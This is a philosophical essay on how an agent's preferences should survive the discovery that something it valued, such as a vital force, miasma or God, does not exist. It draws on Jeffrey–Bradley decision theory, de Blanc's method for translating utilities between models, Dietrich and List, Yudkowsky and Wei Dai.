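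Cholera aside, Londoners also had reason to want clean air because sewage stinks. Most would have preferred air that didn't smell even if it made no difference to cholera deaths. Halliday reports that the "Great Stink" of 1858 focused legislators on the sewage problem and led them to let the engineer Joseph Bazalgette go ahead with his plan for London's main drainage. We can't tell how much of their concern was about disease and how much was disgust. The disgust didn't depend on miasma theory, so they had no reason to give it up along with the theory.

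Bazalgette's drains were worth having on either theory. London's last cholera epidemic, in 1866, struck an area that his system did not yet protect, and Halliday says that this helped Snow's view gain official acceptance. In 1884 the German bacteriologist Robert Koch isolated the bacterium that causes cholera. *Causal narratives in public health* mentions that after Bazalgette's death in 1891 the British press praised him for saving many lives. So losing a theory isn't always a reason to stop a practice based on it. The Romans drained swamps because they thought something in swamp air caused disease. Draining reduced malaria anyway, because it removed mosquitoes' breeding places, and a Roman who stopped draining when he gave up the theory would have made things worse.

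Public health officials later made a mistake of this kind. In 1910 the American official Charles Chapin urged his colleagues to concentrate on infection by contact and to discard airborne infection as a working hypothesis. He complained that it was impossible to teach people to avoid contact infection while they believed air was the main carrier. He was right that many diseases blamed on the air spread in other ways, but he went too far. In an experiment completed in 1962, William Wells, Robert Riley and Cretyl Mills piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years, and about three animals a month caught the disease. None did in a second group whose air had passed under germ-killing ultraviolet light. Fresh air had been a real means of preventing some diseases, and people who gave up miasma theory undervalued it for decades.

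### When the outcome disappears too

Giving up the miasma theory did not put the outcome in doubt, because people die of cholera whether or not miasma exists. Other outcomes may be lost along with the means. A believer might take part in a ritual to receive grace, and want grace in order to be saved. If she stops believing in grace, then according to the argument, she should go back to what she wanted it for, which was salvation. But her new picture of the world probably has no place for salvation either.

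She can still kneel and light candles whatever she believes, but she wanted the ritual for the sake of grace, so being able to perform it doesn't help. Strohmaier and Messerli make the same point with an example of two people who believe in God. One obeys God's commands because she wants to do good and believes that God commands what is good. The other does good because she wants to obey God and believes that God commands it. They might behave identically for years. If both stop believing in God, the first still wants to do good and has lost only what she took to be a reliable guide to it. The second can still describe doing good, but she has lost her reason to do it.

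The best reply is to apply the argument again at each step. If the believer wanted salvation partly because it would free her from the fear of death, she can ask whether something else, perhaps friendship or philosophy, would do that. She can continue until she reaches something that her new picture of the world still contains. But if she wanted salvation for its own sake, her reasons end there without reaching anything that survives. The premise about surviving outcomes must therefore concern the end of the chain, because the survival of an earlier step isn't enough.

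### When there is no other known means

The vital force may have been the physician's only idea about how to keep people healthy. Once it is gone, she still prefers health to sickness by 10 points, but as far as she knows every treatment is worth 6 points, so her values don't help her choose between treatments.

They can still give her a reason to look for a better treatment. Suppose she thinks a new diet is equally likely to raise the chance of health to 80% or lower it to 40%. The average is 60%, so prescribing the diet is worth 6, the same as doing nothing. But if she could find out which it does from a small trial, she could prescribe the diet only if it works. She would then be equally likely to have a treatment worth 8 or to go back to doing nothing, worth 6, for an average of 7. The trial is therefore worth 1 point for every later patient, less its cost, and this value comes entirely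 from her existing desire for health.

Some ends have no available means. An alchemist who wanted an elixir so that he would never die will still want never to die after he gives up alchemy, and no research in his lifetime is likely to help him. Harsanyi observes that the means at our disposal often decide which ends we pursue, as when someone goes to the worse of two concerts because she can't afford the better one. The alchemist might sensibly spend his remaining years on something he can achieve, though he would still take the elixir if someone handed it to him. So the argument is right about what he values, but its conclusion that he can choose between actions on that basis holds only if he has some prospect of finding a means.

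### When the agent has forgotten the reason

Another difficulty arises if the agent never kept a record of why she valued P. She may have learned long ago that a strong vital force was good for patients, then forgotten the reason. Harsanyi thought that people acquire many preferences without noticing how. For example, someone who had a bad teacher might dislike a stranger years later for having the same accent, without realising why. He also thought that ready-made preferences are often useful because they save us from deciding afresh what to drink every morning. A physician with a busy ward has much the same reason to remember "keep the vital force strong" and not the theory behind it.

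She can't tell from the number 9 alone whether P was a means or an end, but this matters less than it might seem, because she doesn't need to transfer the 9 points to another proposition. If she also wants her patients to be healthy, that desire already has its full strength, and she can act on it without remembering that it was once her reason for valuing the vital force. She can also apply the formal test by imagining a choice between H without P and P without H. Her answer would show what she cares about now, which might differ from what she cared about when she first learned the rule, since people sometimes come to value for its own sake something they once valued only as a means.

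The difficulty is more serious for an apprentice who learned to protect the vital force but never learned why. Her teacher did it for the sake of health, but the apprentice has no desire for health to fall back on unless she got it from somewhere else. She probably did. Harsanyi held that people share much the same basic desires, including desires for good health, security and friendship, though the strength of those desires varies. An observer could explain the teacher's reasons to the apprentice and expect her to recognise them as reasons of her own. If an agent didn't share those desires, the explanation would still be accurate, but it would not give the agent a reason to protect health.

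The three premises therefore need some tightening. P must pass the test for outcomes that are specific enough, the outcome at the end of the chain must survive, and the agent must desire that outcome whether or not she remembers P. An agent who meets these conditions loses none of her ends when she loses P. Whether she can act on them depends on what she can find out about other means. In the case of cholera, finding out took London's officials 17 years from Snow's first publication.

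## If it was valued for its own sake, what is left to guide choice?

Agent Two cared only about the vital force. She was glad when a patient recovered, but only because healthy patients tended to have a strong vital force. According to the argument, giving up the vital force leaves her with no basis for choosing, since she never wanted it for the sake of anything else. This follows from her numbers if she rules P out, but not if she drops the distinction between P and not-P.

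### Agent Two after the discovery

If Agent Two rules P out, she deletes the two worlds she valued at 10. The vital force is weak in both remaining worlds, and she valued both at 0. Joyce's formula leaves them at 0 and Bradley's raises both to 5, so either way she is indifferent between health and sickness. She is therefore also indifferent between treatments, because a treatment can only change the chances of health or sickness.

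Agent Two can still boil the ward's water, but nothing in her values favours doing so. Agent One had a reason to look for a treatment even when she knew of none that worked. A trial of the new diet has no value to Agent Two, because she would be equally content with any result.

She is indifferent only if she is certain that no patient has a strong vital force. Suppose she thought there was still one chance in a million that a patient had a strong vital force. She would still value all the worlds without it equally, so she would base every choice on that chance. She would sacrifice the health of the whole ward for a tonic that raised the chance to two in a million.

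If she drops the distinction instead, health and sickness keep the desirabilities they had before the discovery, 7.5 and 1.25, so she still prefers health by 6.25 points. Boiling the water raises the chance of health from 60% to 75%, which is worth about 0.94 points to her. Since her algebra contains only two worlds and she prefers the healthy one, she will rank every treatment as Agent One does.

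So whether she has anything left to guide her depends on how she removes P, which the argument doesn't mention.

### Has the leftover preference lost its ground?

The preference that survives merging faces a serious objection. Agent Two's 6.25 points are the product of two numbers. She valued a strong vital force 10 points more than a weak one, and she thought a strong vital force was more likely in a healthy patient than in a sick one by 3/4 − 1/8 = 0.625. She has now given up the belief behind the 0.625 but kept the 6.25 points that depended on it.

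Merging also has an odd effect on what she is willing to do. Suppose she had always known of a bandage that made patients healthier without affecting their vital force. It was worthless to her while she was a vitalist. After merging, she has a reason to use it, although all she has learned is that the thing she cared about doesn't exist.

The oddity disappears if she repairs her beliefs, as the physician did, before she merges. She then believes that no patient, healthy or sick, has a strong vital force, and she values all such patients at 0. If she merges after that, health and sickness both come out at 0, the same result as deleting. The leftover preference therefore came from averaging with beliefs she had already rejected.

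Someone could defend Agent Two by saying that her new preference needs no ground. Once she has merged the worlds, her algebra contains no more specific description than "the patient is healthy." The 7.5 is no longer an average over anything, so it doesn't rest on any belief she still holds, true or false. Hume would not have called the preference unreasonable, since he thought a desire could be unreasonable only because of an accompanying false belief. And Agent One can't give a further reason for wanting people to be healthy either.

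This shows that the preference is coherent, but not that Agent Two had a reason to adopt it. When she merged the worlds, she already knew that health had never been a sign of anything she wanted. The reply is more convincing for a physician who has welcomed recoveries for thirty years and finds, on reflection, that she is still glad of them. But the physician has probably come to care about health for its own sake, in which case her desirabilities should have shown two terminal values before the discovery. The argument seems right that an agent who wanted only P, and remembers this, cannot get a new goal from her old values.

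### Agents who want more than one thing

Most people want several things for their own sakes. Suppose a mixed agent gives 6 points to a strong vital force and 4 to health. She values a world with both goods at 10, one with only the vital force at 6, one with only health at 4 and one with neither at 0. With the same probabilities as before, her desirabilities are 9.6 for P, 1.2 for not-P, 8.5 for health and 0.75 for sickness. These look much like the desirabilities of Agents One and Two.

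The table below gives the number of points by which each agent prefers health to sickness.

| Agent | Before the discovery | After ruling P out | After dropping the distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent One | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent Two | 6.25 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Mixed agent | 7.75 | 4 | 7.75 |

If the mixed agent rules P out, she still prefers health by the 4 points she gave it for its own sake. The objection to Agent Two's leftover preference applies only to the other 3.75 points, which came from treating health as a sign of the vital force (6 × 0.625).

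They are also enough to guide her choices. Multiplying every desirability by the same positive number changes none of an agent's choices, so once the vital force was gone, a physician who gave health only 0.01 points would still choose treatments exactly as Agent One does. A reader of Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, a LessWrong post about how people face changes of this kind, raised a similar case. Suppose a believer always put God's displeasure ahead of every other consideration, so that her other preferences almost never affected what she did. If she stops believing in God, those other preferences suddenly control all her behaviour. They give her plenty of guidance, though she may act so differently that her friends find her unrecognisable.

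*A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) presents a model that fits the mixed agent well. It describes alternatives by their positions on several dimensions, only some of which matter to the agent at a given time. Under the paper's conditions, an alternative's utility is the sum of the values the agent gives to its position on each dimension that matters. If a dimension stops mattering, its term drops out of the sum and the others stay the same. In the paper's example, a wine drinker might judge wines by colour, sweetness and price and ignore acidity. Someone who stopped caring about colour could still choose by sweetness and price.

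This works only if each value adds to the total independently of the others. Another physician might want patients to be healthy through a strong vital force, and see no value in either health or a strong vital force without the other. She gives 10 to the world with both and 0 to the other three. If she rules P out, she is as indifferent as Agent Two, although if asked beforehand she would have said that she cared about health. A believer who thinks kindness has value only if God approves of it is in the same position.

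An agent therefore loses all guidance only if everything she values for its own sake depends on what she has lost. This is true of an agent with a single terminal value, such as Agent Two, and it can also be true of an agent who seems to have several.

### Letting the value lapse

Agent Two could accept the result of ruling P out and let her old value lapse. She needs only her old desirabilities and the discovery to do this. She doesn't reinterpret P as a means or adopt anything new in its place.

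Agent Two still wants there to be a vital force after her desire lapses in this sense. By Joyce's formula, the average value of her situation falls from 5 to 0, while Agent One's stays at 6 once Agent One has repaired her beliefs. The discovery is terrible news for Agent Two because her values haven't changed. If chemists announced that they had found a vital force after all, she would be delighted. For now, her desire has no effect on what she does, because no action open to her would satisfy it.

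This response has the advantage of not giving the agent a substitute she never asked for. Someone who wants ghosts to be happy doesn't get what she wants if a friend cheers up the neighbours instead. The response also has a fairly small downside for the mixed agent, since she still pursues health. But it leaves Agent Two with no reason to do anything, including look for another response.

### Translating old states into new ones

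She might instead look for a successor, something in her new picture of the world that can take over P's value. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth explains why this is hard for anyone trying to help her, such as an AI system. The system's predictions may be wrong if it reasons with her old picture, but a better picture may not contain the things she values. It therefore needs a way to translate between the two pictures.

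De Blanc proposed a method for doing this automatically. His agent has a model with a finite list of hidden states. Each action moves the world from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces each possible observation with a certain probability. A utility function U gives a number to every state in the old model. To extend it to the new model, de Blanc builds a map, φ, that matches each new state with one or more old states and gives each match a probability. The utility of a new state s is then an average over its matches:

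U_new(s) = φ(o₁ | s) · U(o₁) + … + φ(oₙ | s) · U(oₙ)

Here φ(o₁ | s) is the probability with which the map matches s to the old state o₁.

To choose φ, de Blanc also builds a map from old states to new ones. The agent can then predict the result of an action in a new state in two ways. It can use the new model directly, or it can translate the state into old terms, predict with the old model and translate the answer back. If the maps are good, the two predictions will nearly agree. De Blanc measures their disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. He adds up the disagreements for every action and for the observations, in both directions, and looks for the pair of maps with the lowest total.

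De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a four-square corridor and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It got stuck at different solutions on different runs, and he kept the best of ten. That map matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and splits the middle square about evenly between the two old interior squares. The right-hand end therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as one would hope.

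The agent's goal was easy to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four squares, the same map would have given the fourth of the five squares a utility of 1 and the third about 0.5. That answer seems reasonable, but others would too.

Both operations on Agent Two's algebra amount to maps of this kind. If we match "healthy" with "strong and healthy" with probability 3/4 and with "weak and healthy" with probability 1/4, health gets a value of 7.5, the same as when she drops the distinction. If we match it only with "weak and healthy", health gets a value of 0, as when she rules P out. We could also match "healthy" with "strong and healthy" and "sick" with "weak and sick", which gives them values of 10 and 0 and turns Agent Two into Agent One.

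De Blanc's method chooses between these maps by comparing how the models behave, which Agent Two's desirabilities don't show. Suppose that in Agent Two's old model, strong, healthy patients stayed well for years, while weak ones soon fell ill. In her new model, healthy patients in general stay well for years. They behave most like the strong, healthy patients in the old model, so the method would probably match the two. The choice doesn't depend on how Agent Two felt about the vital force. De Blanc requires that the names of the states make no difference, so only their place in the structure counts.

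De Blanc expects a good match because both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other. This reasoning is fair when the old model had a corridor's length slightly wrong. It is much less convincing for vital forces or demons, where the old model was wrong about what the agent valued. The method has to match every new state with something, so it would find a successor even for appeasing demons. A high total disagreement might serve as a warning, but de Blanc sets no level at which the agent should give up.

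Translating a state into the new model and back again gives a better idea of whether anything was lost. In the corridor, the right-hand end comes back as itself with near certainty, and each interior square does so about 85% of the time, so the goal has survived under a new description. No pair of maps could recover all four of Agent Two's worlds this reliably, because the new model has only two.

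Under stricter definitions, a translation may not exist, which is an advantage here. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a translation as a linear function that turns one model's description of each case into exactly the other model's description. If two healthy patients differed only in their vital force, the new model would describe them identically and the old one would not, so no function could recover the old descriptions from the new ones.

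In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be sure in advance that a concept will translate. They consider a hidden variable that an agent uses to explain two separate observations. Once the agent knows the variable, neither observation must give further information about the other, and the agent must be able to work out the variable from either observation alone. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two distant portions of the gas have the same temperature, so measuring either one reveals it. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one portion gives no further information about the other.

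Wentworth and Lorell prove that a variable of this kind can be worked out from the hidden variables of any other model, if that model makes the same predictions about the two observations and fully explains the connection between them. They also prove that no other variables have this guarantee, and that approximate versions of both results hold. So de Blanc's agent with a temperature goal is unlikely to lose that goal when it adopts quantum mechanics. The physician's evidence does not show that the vital force is such a variable, because even when she knew that a patient was healthy, she had only a 75% chance of being right about the vital force.

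If a concept meets the theorem's conditions, the better model still contains it, so it hasn't been eliminated. A concept that fails them may still happen to translate. The theorem therefore helps identify cases that only look like elimination. It doesn't supply a successor for something that never existed. De Blanc's method does, but only by adding assumptions about which resemblances count, and he himself calls it ad hoc. The method also assumes that the agent's possible observations and actions stay the same, so it doesn't cover a physician whose new microscope makes new observations possible.

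### Rescuing what the value was tracking

Yudkowsky suggests looking for what the old value was responding to. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, he imagines people who value warmth for its own sake, and want the world to be warm as well as to feel warm themselves. Physicists then show that heat consists of disordered particle motion. Yudkowsky thinks someone who despairs at living in a universe without real heat should instead conclude that she has the heat she wanted and now knows what it consists of. His default rule is that when X turns out to consist of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X.

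Yudkowsky doesn't think consistency requires this. An agent who has erased all concern for warmth is consistent, and so is an agent who values the motion of particles just as people valued warmth. Neither wants to become the other, so someone who is still confused can't choose between them by asking which is more coherent. He appeals to her intuitions instead, and argues that it isn't very sensible to become an agent whose utility function is zero everywhere. That fairly describes Agent Two after she rules P out.

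Heat, like light, is an easy case because the physics contains something that does nearly everything people thought heat did. The vital force is closer to Yudkowsky's next example, in which people who liked warmth came to believe that it was a fluid called caloric and built a moral theory on the goodness of caloric. When they learn that there is no such fluid, they could give up, or they could look for whatever most resembles caloric, which might be electricity. Yudkowsky prefers that they go back to the feelings about warmth they had before the theory and attach those feelings to the true account of heat. He would also want someone who equated goodness with God's commands to return to the moral feelings that led her to that theory and see what they respond to in a world without God.

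To apply this to Agent Two, we need to know how she came to value the vital force. Perhaps as a girl she loved to see people lively and hated to see them listless, and her teachers then told her that liveliness was the vital force at work. If so, she can go back to caring about liveliness, which her new picture still contains. In that case, P was a mistaken theory about what she fundamentally wanted, and her desirabilities were based on that theory.

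But another physician with the same desirabilities might have no earlier stage to return to. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who evolved to obey a Hive Queen and whose most basic feelings represent her as knowing everything. When they begin to suspect that she doesn't, they have no earlier stage to return to either. They might decide to obey a queen who merely knows a lot, or try to build one who knows as much as possible. Either way, they are extending their old value to something new. An agent who had valued the vital force from birth would have to do the same, and it would be hard to say that she had wanted the result all along.

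Going back can also remove too much. Yudkowsky points out that the belief that God created all souls equal seems to have contributed to opposition to slavery. Someone who went back to the feelings she had before she had any religious beliefs might lose her commitment to equal rights along with her theology. He leaves open how many of a person's explicit moral beliefs a rescue should preserve. This seems to me the weakest point of the proposal, because many of our most admirable values have some factual mistake in their history.

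Even a careful rescue may have more than one possible result. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) gives the example of two people with almost identical values who both object to coercion. Both adopt an improved picture of the mind, as made up of parts that can put pressure on one another, for instance through guilt. One decides that coercion is wrong only between people, and goes on forcing herself to do her duty. The other decides that coercion within a mind is bad too, and stops being so hard on herself. Nothing in their old values shows that either made a mistake.

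### Valuing whatever fills a role

Some of these cases make more sense if the agent valued whatever filled a certain role. A courtier who is loyal to whoever is king will transfer his loyalty to the heir when the king dies, while one who was devoted to the man himself will only mourn. The first courtier needn't regard the king as a means to anything, so a terminal value can pass to something new in this way.

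Agent Two may similarly have valued whatever keeps a body alive and repairs it. She thought a single force did this, but she now believes that the immune system, the circulation and the chemistry of the cells do it together, and she can value those. To check that she doesn't want them only as a means to health, we can ask whether she would still prefer a patient to have a stronger immune system if he were certain to stay well. If she would, she has kept her terminal value and learned more about its object, so P was not really eliminated.

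The extra information needed is a description of the role and evidence about what fills it. The immune system is a good candidate for at least part of the role if the description is "what repairs the body", but nothing in her new picture of the world can fill it if the description adds "and isn't physical". Sometimes several things each fill part of a role. Yudkowsky, for example, imagines people who had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one kind of warmth, and who would have to decide whether to value both.

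People may also invent the role afterwards, since almost anyone who has lost something can say that she really wanted whatever would do the same job. The claim is more credible if she would have accepted an alternative before the discovery. If the vitalist physician would have dismissed a purely chemical means of repairing the body as a poor imitation of what she valued, but now embraces it, she has probably adopted a new value.

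### Asking what made it attractive

Dietrich and List's later paper *Where do preferences come from?* (2012) suggests another way to question Agent Two. They hold that an agent prefers one alternative to another because of the alternatives' properties. Only some properties motivate her at any time. Her preferences depend on those properties and on a "weighing relation", which ranks combinations of properties. The weighing relation stays fixed when the set of motivating properties changes.

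The main example is a choice among four cakes, one for each combination of sweet or not sweet and healthy or unhealthy. When both properties motivate the agent, she prefers any healthy cake to any unhealthy one and uses sweetness to choose between equally healthy cakes. If sweetness stops motivating her, she becomes indifferent between the two healthy cakes but still prefers them to the others. If neither property motivates her, she is indifferent among all four.

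The mixed agent is like the person who loses interest in sweetness, and Agent Two is like the person whom neither property motivates. One of Dietrich and List's axioms requires an agent to be indifferent between alternatives with the same motivating properties. Health was never a motivating property for Agent Two, so on this model she can't be left with a preference for it. This supports the view that she should correct her beliefs before she merges her worlds.

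Dietrich and List are mainly interested in changes of attention or mood, in which a person may keep all her beliefs, and they didn't design their model for elimination. But *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List 2013) mentions one simple account on which a distinction can't motivate someone who doesn't draw it. People who never distinguish between worlds with an even and an odd number of grains of sand can't base a choice on that difference. For the same reason, an agent who has lost P from her algebra can't be motivated by it. If she returned to vitalism in old age, the fixed weighing relation would restore her old preference, which she couldn't recover from her desirabilities after deleting the worlds with P.

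The model helps her find a successor to the vital force if it attracted her because of properties that other things can have. Suppose she says that she loved it because it made people lively and because no machine could have it. Her new picture still contains lively people, so she can go on preferring them to listless ones. If it treats living bodies as a kind of machine, her second reason no longer applies. Harsanyi's view that people want things for the qualities they believe them to have suggests that it will often be worth asking her what attracted her to the vital force.

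Her old preferences may still not settle what she should want. Dietrich and List show that an agent's preferences fix the agent's weighing relation only for combinations of properties that the agent has to compare. If she used to think only a vital force could make anyone lively, she never had to rank a patient whose liveliness was purely mechanical. She now has to decide how much such liveliness is worth, and she may be forming a new value by doing so.

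In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that the model explains much about reasons. He imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, when the coffee is in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. We could predict her choice just as well by supposing that she cares about the cup's colour. He thinks Dietrich and List don't give an informative account of which property counts. We could find out by swapping the cups, much as we could separate Agents One and Two by offering them a healthy patient with a weak vital force. But we can now run the vital force test only by asking the physician to imagine such a patient.

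Schwarz also points out that people give two kinds of reasons. Someone might say she is carrying an umbrella because it is raining or because she wants to stay dry. The rain matters only because it makes the umbrella a means of staying dry, while her wish to stay dry explains why she prefers one outcome to another. So if the physician says that she loved the vital force because it cured people, she has given a reason like the rain, and P was a means. If she names liveliness and thinks of it as part of what having a vital force is, the case is less clear. If she says that she loved it because it was a vital force, there is no further property to look for, and her answer only confirms that P was terminal.

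### Why people seem to cope

Few people who lose something they valued for its own sake become indifferent to everything. Wei Dai suggests that this is partly because they avoid the full problem. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house, with a goal defined in terms of everyday objects such as coins and furniture. A prankster replaces the robot's model of the world with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function no longer receives the kind of input it was written for, so the program crashes.

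Humans who learn physics can still make choices. According to Dai, this is because they keep their everyday picture of the world, in which there are selves, other people and ordinary matter, and leave their values attached to it. They use physics only for particular problems, as extra rules for making predictions, so they don't have to work out which arrangements of particles count as pain before deciding to help someone in pain.

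This explains well why physics does so little damage to people's values. It applies less well to the vital force, because the physician believes it doesn't exist and hasn't just found a more detailed description of it. One reader of Dai's post made the same distinction, and thought it much harder to deal with something that isn't real than with something that merely isn't fundamental. If the physician kept her old picture for everyday use, she would have to go on treating patients according to a theory she thinks is false.

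The severity of a crisis must depend at least as much on how much of what a person valued depended on the thing that has gone as on how much her picture of the world changes. Dai doubts that losing faith in God, the main example in *Ontological crisis*, is a severe case, because a world of people and matter is much like a world of gods, people and matter with zero gods, and both are far more familiar than a world of particles. The believer's picture does change little by comparison, but Agent Two's picture changes by only one proposition and she loses everything she cares about. A believer who also loves her children and her garden is like the mixed agent. Having other things to care about probably explains more of people's resilience than any skill at translating values.

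Dai is less confident than Yudkowsky that our values can always be rescued. Evolution put our picture of the world together haphazardly, and there may be no principled way to translate values that depend on it. Dai therefore thinks nihilism deserves more serious consideration than it usually gets. Another reader reported that, after he stopped believing the universe has meaning, he went through a nihilistic crisis for about two weeks. He came out of it by concluding that he cares about things because of how he is made, and said this turned out better than what he had before. His caring seems to have outlasted the belief that was supposed to justify it. It is unclear from his account whether his caring had never depended on that belief or whether, like Agent Two after merging, he had kept a preference whose original basis was gone.

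Keeping the everyday picture also works only while it gives clear answers. Dai expects trouble if there are ever many copies of one person, or minds that merge into groups without clear boundaries. Someone who wants everyone to have an equal say would then have to decide whether a thousand copies of one voter get one vote or a thousand, which her old idea of a person doesn't determine.

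## What are Bradley's basic desires, and do they mark out what is terminal?

So far we have stated in the tables what each physician wanted for its own sake. With a real physician we would have to find this out, and her desirabilities for health and the vital force would be a poor guide, since Agents One and Two had such similar numbers. Bradley's work on preference change distinguishes fundamental desires from derived ones. If the fundamental desires are the terminal ones, we could list them before the physician reads the chemistry book and then check which ones she still has afterwards.

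Bradley was assessing a claim from economics when he drew this division, and the claim itself affects whether anyone could be like Agent Two.

### Can tastes stay fixed?

When economists can't otherwise explain a change in behaviour, they often attribute it to a change in tastes. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists instead treat tastes as stable over time and much the same in everyone, and look for changes in prices or incomes.

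Stigler and Becker's method depends on distinguishing the goods people buy from the "commodities" they produce for themselves with those goods, their time and their skills. Only the commodities matter to people directly. On this account, someone who listens to more music every year has always wanted music appreciation, and practice has made her better at producing it, even though she seems to be acquiring a taste for music. If an hour of listening gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener three, the experienced listener needs a third as much time for each unit, so she consumes more appreciation.

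Heroin works the other way. The commodity is euphoria, and using heroin now makes euphoria harder to produce later. A user who won't accept much less euphoria therefore takes more and more heroin, even as the amount of euphoria falls.

According to both explanations, something a person seems to want for itself is a means to something else. If such explanations worked in every case, nobody could be Agent Two. Her love of the vital force would really be a desire for some commodity that everyone wants, such as health, and the chemistry book would only deprive her of a supposed means of producing it.

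Stigler and Becker admit that they can't prove their thesis directly, and ask economists to judge it by how much it explains. It does yield some predictions, such as that a tax on a harmful addictive good should change addicts' consumption relatively little. But Strohmaier and Messerli object that heroin interferes with the nervous system, where preferences presumably reside, so it would be surprising if it never changed a fundamental preference. Bradley complains that the changes in belief invented to keep tastes fixed may be just as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace. This seems a serious risk in Agent Two's case. If she insists that she wouldn't care about a healthy patient with a weak vital force, an economist could still say that she wants a commodity called "vitality". But unless positing this commodity helps predict her behaviour, the economist has only renamed her terminal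 value.

### Three models of preference change

Bradley examines the thesis in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009). He explains an agent's preferences by her information, her prior beliefs and her fundamental desires. His models differ in which of these can change.

| Model | Information | Prior beliefs | Fundamental desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Can change | Fixed | Fixed |
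| Jeffrey conditioning | Can change | Can change | Fixed |
| Generalised conditioning | Can change | Can change | Can change |

An example from Bradley's earlier paper illustrates the difference. Someone prefers white wine to red, then learns that red wine reduces the chance of a heart attack and comes to prefer red. Suppose she values white at 10 if she avoids a heart attack and 0 if she has one, and red at 9 and −1 in the same two cases. She thinks white carries a 20% risk of a heart attack. She thinks red carries a 5% risk if it protects the heart and a 25% risk if it doesn't, and that there is a 25% chance it protects the heart. (The risks are exaggerated to keep the arithmetic simple.) White is then worth 8, and red is worth 0.25 × 8.5 + 0.75 × 6.5 = 7.

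If she becomes certain that red protects the heart, she can use classical conditioning, and red rises to 8.5. If she only half remembers an article about it, she may raise the probability from 25% to 80% without becoming certain. Jeffrey conditioning handles this case:

new pr(B) = pr(B | A₁) · new pr(A₁) + … + pr(B | Aₙ) · new pr(Aₙ)

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the possibilities whose probabilities have shifted, which in her case are that red protects the heart and that it doesn't. Red is now worth 0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 6.5 = 8.1. Either way she now prefers red, although she likes the two wines exactly as she did before. (These figures leave out the constant that Bradley's formula for conditional desirability adds to every option.)

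Generalised conditioning also covers someone who simply goes off white wine. For each possibility A whose desirability has changed, and for any more specific version of it, "A and X":

new v(A and X) = v(A and X) − v(A) + new v(A)

If white drops from 8 to 5, every more specific way of drinking white drops by the same 3 points. The drinker now prefers red even though she has learned nothing about her heart. Becker's thesis rules out explaining her new preference this way, because it requires fundamental desires to stay fixed.

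None of the three models covers the physician's case. According to Strohmaier and Messerli, even generalised conditioning applies only when an agent changes her preferences over a given set of alternatives, not when she loses a preference altogether or loses awareness of an alternative. Bradley proposes a separate rule, for a smaller domain, to handle such losses. Still, the three models rely on a notion of fundamental desire that we can apply to the physician.

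### The value of a single world

Bradley calls the value of a single world its "fundamental desirability". Given these values and the agent's beliefs, Jeffrey's formula determines the desirability of every other proposition. Fundamental desirabilities could also be called "basic desires". Bradley later uses "basic" more loosely when he applies it to a liking for chocolate ice cream, since many different worlds contain chocolate ice cream.

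Strohmaier and Messerli give his condition for fundamental desires to stay the same, where v* is desirability after the change and w and w′ are any two worlds:

v*(w) ≥ v*(w′) if and only if v(w) ≥ v(w′)

The wine drinker meets this condition when she learns about her heart. She violates it when she comes to like white wine less, because the value she gives to drinking white without a heart attack falls from 10 to 7, below the 9 she gives to drinking red without one.

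The condition compares the order of worlds and doesn't require their numerical desirabilities to stay the same, because these can change with the agent's confidence. The philosopher David Lewis once assumed that the desirability of a proposition doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks it is. Bradley and Stefánsson show in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that this assumption contradicts Jeffrey's theory, even for worlds. As an agent becomes more confident of a proposition, learning that it is true tells her less, and its desirability approaches that of the tautology. If Agent One became certain that her patient was healthy and had a strong vital force, the desirability of that world would fall from 10 to 6, even though she would be just as pleased with the patient's condition.

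Order alone is too weak a test, though. The mixed agent gave 6 points to a strong vital force and 4 to health, so she valued the four worlds at 10, 6, 4 and 0. If she changes the points to 9 and 1, the worlds are worth 10, 9, 1 and 0, and their order stays the same. But before the change, she would have chosen guaranteed health without the vital force, worth 4, over a gamble with a 30% chance of both goods and a 70% chance of neither, worth 3. Now she would choose the gamble, because health alone is worth only 1. That looks like a change in what she fundamentally wants, so the test should also consider the relative distances between the worlds' values.

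### Derived value and instrumental value

Agent Two cared about nothing except the vital force, yet her desire for it is derived under Bradley's division. The 10 she gave to P is an average over two worlds, one where the patient is healthy and one where the patient is sick. Agent One's desire for health is derived in the same way. So is the desire for almost anything a person could name as an ultimate end, because people's ends don't specify most of the facts that make up a world.

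"Derived" here means only that a number is an average over more specific cases. Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, calls an instrumental desire "extrinsic" and says there is nothing attractive in the means as such. Agent Two, however, did find the vital force attractive as such. Being healthy with a strong vital force is one way for a patient to have a strong vital force, not a further result that she wanted the vital force to produce. Similarly, someone who loves hill walking may enjoy dry walks more than wet ones. Her desire to go walking averages over both, but that doesn't make walking a means to a dry walk.

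The two ideas are easy to confuse because Spohn, like many decision theorists, takes expected utility as the standard way to represent extrinsic desires, and expected utilities are also averages. The ideas are closer in the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage. As Strohmaier and Messerli explain, Savage separates acts, states of the world and consequences. Utilities belong to consequences, and acts have only expected utilities, much as in Yudkowsky's small decision system. Suppose someone thinks a university has a 40% chance of being disposed to accept her and, counting the effort of applying, values acceptance at 20 and rejection at −10. Then applying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2, and she wants to apply because of what it might lead to.

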